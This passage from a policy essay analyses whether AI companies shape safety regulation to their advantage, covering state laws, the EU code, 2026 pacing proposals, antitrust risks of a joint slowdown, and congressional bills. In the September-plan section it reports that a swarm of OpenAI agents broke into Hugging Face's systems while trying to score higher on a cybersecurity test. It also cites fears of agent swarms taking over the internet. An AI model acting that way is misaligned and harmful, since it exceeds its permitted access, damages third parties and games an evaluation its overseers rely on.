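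OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for New York's law when Hochul signed it, and also asked for a federal law. By then they knew New York's law would largely follow California's.

### What each side got

The table compares the main demands with the two laws. The advocates' column shows the strictest version in a bill they backed.

| Provision | Advocates' demand | Companies' demand | Final text |
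|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | A plan giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Anthropic: a published plan with contents the company chooses | Both states: a published plan, largely of the company's design, which it must follow |
| Release of dangerous models | No release while an unreasonable risk remains | Anthropic: no enforcement before harm, except for failing to publish or follow a plan, dishonesty or imminent danger | No ban in either state |
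| Outside audits | Required | Opponents of SB 53: objected | Not required in either state |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Anthropic: 15 days | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Anthropic: employees only, on fewer subjects | California: employees who work on safety risks. New York: no special protection |
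| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost, then 30% (SB 1047); $10 million (SB 53) | Opponents of SB 53: objected | California: $1 million. New York: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | A new agency for frontier models | Anthropic: no new agency | California: existing agencies. New York: a new office that can write rules |
| Liability for catastrophes | A duty to take reasonable care | Anthropic: consider the quality of the plan. Meta: feared liability for open models | Left to existing law |
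| Prices | Uniform and public | Anthropic: delete | No rule |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks | Anthropic: delete | No rule |

The companies won most of these arguments, at least in California. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the September amendments are better evidence than usual of industry influence, because the committee said why it made them. But proving corrosive capture would still require showing that the public lost something. It seems likely that the public did lose something on the reporting of stolen models, but this is less clear for audits, since few qualified auditors existed in 2025 and the requirement was five years away.

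### Shielded from rivals, or doing what they already did?

A rule can favour an established company by excluding its rivals or by making them copy it. It excludes rivals if copying the company isn't enough to comply. For example, an official might refuse them a licence, or the rule might exempt products already on sale, as the tobacco law did for old cigarettes. If the rule only requires what the company already does, rivals can comply by doing the same.

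Suppose one developer spends $20 million a year on safety tests and reports, and a rival spends $5 million. A law requiring the first developer's programme would cost the rival an extra $15 million a year and the first developer nothing, which gives the first developer an advantage. But the law would also stop the first developer from cutting its own programme to $5 million if a third company overtook them both. Wiener used this argument for SB 1047, saying that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what "profit pressures" they will face. A company that expects to cut its safety spending therefore has a reason to oppose even a law that costs it nothing today.

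SB 53 wrote existing company practice into law. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". Its sponsors told legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing. A developer can meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in the system card it already writes for each model. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

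However, the law only loosely binds companies to their existing practice. A developer may weaken its safety framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the example, the first developer could still cut its programme to $5 million, but would have to disclose the cut. The disclosure might embarrass the developer, and that risk is most of what the law adds to a voluntary promise. The state has little capacity to check compliance, since California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff to do it.

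Few of Anthropic's requests would have excluded anyone. Most made SB 1047 cheaper for all developers to comply with or kept small developers outside its scope. Anthropic wanted an agency to be able to raise the threshold but not lower it, and it defended the limit on modified models as a way to confine the law to "larger, better resourced companies". Removing the pricing rule protected Anthropic's freedom to charge customers different prices, but the rule constrained large sellers, so this was ordinary lobbying for less regulation.

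The best evidence that a company acted as a bootlegger is Anthropic's position on liability. Anthropic wanted developers to share responsibility for catastrophes that other people caused with their models, and wanted courts to compare each developer's safety plan with the industry's best practices. It had published the first such plan and would have had an advantage in that comparison. Meta would have been in a much worse position, since it couldn't control what people did with Llama. If this liability rule had stopped Meta from giving away a good model, Anthropic could have charged more for its own.

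The rule also has a straightforward public-interest justification, which Anthropic gave in its August letter. If a law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Anthropic therefore listed a stronger incentive, such as liability, as one of three things it considered essential. It also wanted to keep costs down, and liability could have been very expensive for Anthropic.

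SB 53 doesn't have that incentive. It penalises companies up to $1 million for breaking their own promises, but not for making weak ones. Anthropic endorsed it anyway. If the company had mainly wanted liability, as a bootlegger would, we might have expected it to hold out for it. More likely it decided that a weak law was better than none, or it valued the publicity. Its endorsement shows that it would back duties it already met, but not that it would have backed expensive ones. Its resistance to the 72-hour deadline and to some of the state's audit powers suggests that its enthusiasm had limits.

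Existing practice explains the other companies' positions less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though they had all voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reports that Wiener described SB 1047, too, as codifying commitments that large companies had made. But the bill would have added audits, liability and a ban on some releases, and a company could not have dropped any of these when it became inconvenient. OpenAI's opposition faded once a bill left them out.

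The outcomes of the three bills give some support to Yandle's claim that a rule needs both kinds of supporter. SB 1047 failed with committed advocates and one lukewarm company behind it, while SB 53 passed with most of the same advocates and Anthropic's endorsement. But SB 53 was also a much weaker bill, and the governor's experts had recommended its main ideas, so it might have become law without Anthropic. The RAISE Act passed the legislature despite Anthropic's criticism, then was changed during the governor's review.

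In both states, the legislature passed a strict bill and the governor objected. Governors may worry more than legislators about companies leaving. Newsom boasted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If companies can win concessions by threatening to leave, they don't need a moral argument or Baptist allies, and Yandle's model adds little.

### The European code of practice

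The European Union worked in a different order, passing the AI Act in 2024 and then drafting a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. The act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright, and requires those with the most powerful models to manage "systemic" risks. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers, and published the final version in July 2025 after three earlier drafts.

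The pressure was in the same direction as in America. Birhane and colleagues write that the code became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. Their claim is a single sentence that relies on other researchers, so it is weaker evidence than the Californian committee's list. The drafters could also concede less, because they couldn't remove duties that were in the Act.

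Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright.

Signing the code is weaker evidence of support than endorsing a bill. The companies had to obey the Act whether or not they signed, and the European Commission offered signatories a simpler way to show compliance. This probably explains why Google and OpenAI accepted detailed safety duties in Europe less than a year after opposing SB 1047. Company size doesn't explain who signed, since Meta refused and the much smaller Mistral agreed. xAI's choice is more revealing, because it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks but rejected the one on copyright, which affects what data it can train its models on.

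## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

The laws in California and New York make developers publish what they do about safety, but leave them free to build better models as fast as they can. In September 2026 Amodei proposed limiting how fast they do so, and by December members of Congress had written a bill that would allow such a limit. Limiting development speed affects competition much more directly than requiring safety reports does, so it matters more who would gain from it.

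### The September plan

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares making them safe to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

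Two developments convinced him. One was "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models help build their successors. He says this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The other came that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

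His plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

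Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. That is true of any voluntary arrangement, and it is a good reason to put this one into law.

### Five principles for a law

The November essay proposes five principles for legislation. The first would make companies assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, not just before they sell it. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The last principle, pacing, would let an agency block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements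 in safety.

Parekh points out that the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. Altman asked for something similar in 2023 but was arguing against it by 2025.

Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Companies that ask for federal regulation often want it to override state laws and to shield them from lawsuits if they comply.

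Anthropic has begun to apply small versions of these rules to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to research improvements to later ones. It has also delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

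*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delays with a forecasting model. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining, though longer, would have an effect of only two or three days. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the legal wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027.

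### Endorsements and objections

The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the September essay, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits too. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the companies as begging to be stopped.

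The companies do not all want the same thing. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as safeguards proved effective. But Parekh notes that their essay includes no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Brockman also helps fund Leading the Future, which spent the year opposing state AI rules. He may sincerely want limits that the companies run themselves, but OpenAI gives up very little by endorsing a limit that nobody enforces.

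David Sacks rejected both the fears and the plan. He told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic", as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the new calls for reform. An orchestrated resignation would be good evidence of a campaign, but Sacks would need something like a message or a payment to show that someone arranged it.

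He then called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Congress has not passed a federal law that anyone could have captured, so the plan could at most be an attempt at capture. It would be an odd attempt, since the plan would leave states free to pass stricter laws and victims free to sue.

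Sacks has a better argument about thresholds. On 30 November he criticized a proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Compliance would cost small developers a larger share of their revenue, and their models are less dangerous. This is a good objection to using that threshold alone. California addressed the problem by reserving most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could do the same.

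Other critics want regulation but don't want the companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, then warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety" (ARI, 2026). In Yandle's terms, these groups are Baptists who openly distrust the companies but want some of the same rules. Common Sense Media, OpenAI's partner in the Californian ballot measure, signed the letter.

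### Who gains from a speed limit

In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could read this as a market leader asking to preserve the current competitive order, though the leader might still lose its advantage, depending on which developers the limits applied to.

Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's models three months later, and each company takes six months to develop the first generation. Without a speed limit, better AI would shorten the next two generations to four months and three months. A speed limit would keep every generation at six months.

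| | Months in which the leader's models arrive | Months in which the follower's arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6, 10, 13 | 9, 13, 16 | The follower ends up a full generation behind |
| Limit on both companies | 6, 12, 18 | 9, 15, 21 | The follower stays half a generation behind |
| Limit only on models that advance the frontier | 6, 12, 18 | 9, 13, 16 | The follower overtakes |

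Without a limit, the follower stays three months behind, but those three months cover more progress as development speeds up. A limit on both companies therefore keeps the leader in front but takes away its chance to pull further ahead, which gives the follower time to stay competitive. But a follower that had hoped to win by automating its research first would lose that opportunity.

In the last row, the leader bears nearly all of the burden. Anthropic's own 14-day wait belongs here because it applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". The legal version would cover any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", and who has to wait depends largely on what Congress chooses as the baseline. A leader acting as a bootlegger would want each model compared with the same company's previous one, so that its followers had to wait too.

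Investors do not seem to expect pacing to cost them much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading after the November essay, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. Share prices move for many reasons, but a large expected loss would probably have shown in the price. EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush expected little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing needs.

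Investors in computing have a stake in how AI development is slowed. In September Amodei was considering either capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that become too capable without better safeguards. He now prefers blocking models because it rewards companies for making them safer. Parekh observes that a cap would have directly reduced demand for chips. It could also have left Anthropic paying for computing power it was not allowed to use for research, and the company has committed to buying an enormous amount. Lifland prefers the cap and doubts that anyone can yet judge a model's risk without relying on disputed guesses. Amodei may still be right, but Congress should examine his preference closely because Anthropic gains from it.

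For the public, a slower pace means a smaller risk of disaster and a longer wait for the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a speed limit that delayed it by four months would lead to 2 million more deaths. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion of us, the delay would still save lives on average as long as it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 4,000. Someone who thinks there is no such danger will see only the deaths caused by the delay. But Lifland, who thinks the danger is severe, believes that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, in which case four months might achieve very little.

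### Why an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

On 18 September four consumers who pay for AI models filed a class action over the slowdown, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They say the agreement harms paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026).

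To see why such a case is possible, suppose that two developers can each race or slow down, with these annual profits in billions of dollars:

| | B races | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 12, B earns 1 |
| **A slows down** | A earns 1, B earns 12 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $5 billion apiece. If they could agree to slow down, they would each earn $8 billion, because they would spend less on training new models while customers kept paying for the old ones.

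A safety advocate could correctly describe the two companies in this table as trapped in a dangerous race, and an antitrust lawyer could correctly describe them as competitors who could each make another $3 billion by agreeing to compete less. The companies' profits don't reflect the danger to everybody else, so we can't tell from them whether the agreement is a safety measure or a cartel.

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. However, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

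Even a court that considered the justification might reject it. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to be willing to recommend risking years of litigation.

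The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange a pause like the one Alaga and Schuett proposed, which a failed test would trigger. Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself, and a great deal if they all sign the same contract. A middle option is for each to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back its rivals. Features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as inspections and penalties, are also good evidence that they made an agreement.

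The *Buist* plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails, allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier.

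The complaint uses Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. This seems unfair, since a law-abiding company should ask for permission. Altman's remark is more damaging, but the plaintiffs have to prove that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, not just that they worked together on safety. They could point out that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and that Anthropic later delayed its own, but each company may have decided this independently. The complaint doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake, as Stan notes, and competitors who sincerely fear their products can still form an illegal cartel.

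### An exemption, guidance or a law

Amodei asked for a waiver covering particular conversations and for the government to mediate. An American waiver would not resolve the issue abroad, and Constantin notes that the companies would have no one in Europe to ask for one.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way for companies to hold safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Its argument is strong if the talks concern how to test a model or report an incident, because companies can share that information without restricting what anyone sells. An agreement on how fast to improve products is much harder to fit within existing law.

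Most antitrust experts who answered a survey in November also opposed a formal exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one warns that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several would prefer guidance, such as a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would somewhat reassure the companies, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, so the *Buist* consumers could still have sued.

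Sacks thinks the companies need no legal relief because any of them could slow down today, an argument that Bolt (2026) presents as exposing a bluff in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Anthropic, quoted by Felstead, answers that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" and might leave everyone less safe if the least careful developers caught up. In the example above, the profit of a company that slows down alone falls from $5 billion to $1 billion, while its rival's rises to $12 billion. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause for six months, and none did.

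This is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic should simply stop, but it does less to justify limiting the wait to 14 days. If Anthropic can wait two weeks without visibly losing customers or upsetting investors, it could probably wait four.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. AI companies that can't agree to slow down without antitrust risk may still campaign together for such a statute. In the 1950s truckers sued the railways, arguing that a publicity campaign for laws against trucks broke antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that hurts their rivals. Both a cartel and companies that are honestly afraid of AI would want to ask for such a law.

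### The June order and the October draft

On 10 June 2026, as Axios reported, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July.

An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that the government was in practice running a licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release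 information about the framework.

The withdrawal shows that state control can hurt a company that favours regulation. In Stigler's theory, an industry acquires the power of the state and uses it against competitors, but here the government used that power against the developer that had asked for it most insistently. The department was using export law, so the withdrawal doesn't prove that Anthropic would lose from the rules it asked for. It also suggests another private reason to want an AI law, since clear rules would limit the discretion officials have without one.

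Anthropic's next proposal fits this explanation. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports several other complaints from advocates:

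- The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving it on the market.
- Evaluators could certify themselves, so they would have a reason to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.
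- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim acknowledges that the draft had good provisions on company security and on AI that escapes its developer's control, but thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

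By the end of November Amodei was asking for government-licensed testers and would leave states free to go further in most areas. He still wanted the government to be able to block models, but through a defined process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had asked for this power, been hurt by something like it, tried to make it very hard to use, and then partly relented. Someone who sincerely feared both dangerous AI and arbitrary officials might have wanted the proposed role for the courts. Those fears don't explain letting evaluators certify themselves, which looks more like an attempt to keep audits cheap, unless Anthropic thought nothing stricter could pass.

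### Three bills in Congress

House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, three proposals dealt seriously with frontier AI, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

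| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Release of a model | Government may block it | Needs approval first | Must meet government standards; government may block it |
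| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Regulator may require them |

The FRONTIER Act would probably cost developers the least. They would presumably pay the independent organisations that test their models, but would face no binding federal safety standards. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described the original July version as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. That version would have overridden state laws on the subject, but the revised one would not. The July version's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new bill. In October advocates described the July version as stronger than Anthropic's draft, but even the revised act lacks the binding standards their coalition demanded in September.

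Under the MONITOR Act, developers would also have to wait for approval, and the delay would hurt followers most. Sacks's complaint about "a DMV for AI" applies most to this requirement, though Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A licence with published rules might be an improvement for a company that has had two models withdrawn under export controls.

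The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, which would put more of the cost of testing on taxpayers and settle Karpf's worry about who pays the evaluators. Developers would bear the cost of slower growth if the regulator limited how fast capabilities could increase or how much computing power went into new models. Hashim and colleagues call the Act the strongest of the three proposals, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

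The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, but its model still breaks into a hospital's computers and causes $50 million of damage. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, so under his rule the hospital would bear the loss. The Act would apparently make the developer pay. Anthropic already supports embedded evaluators and a speed limit, so its response to this provision would be better evidence of how much it is willing to pay for safety.

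Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, its limits on growth would begin in September 2028. That is about a year after the latest date Amodei gives for when a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet. In the meantime, a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.
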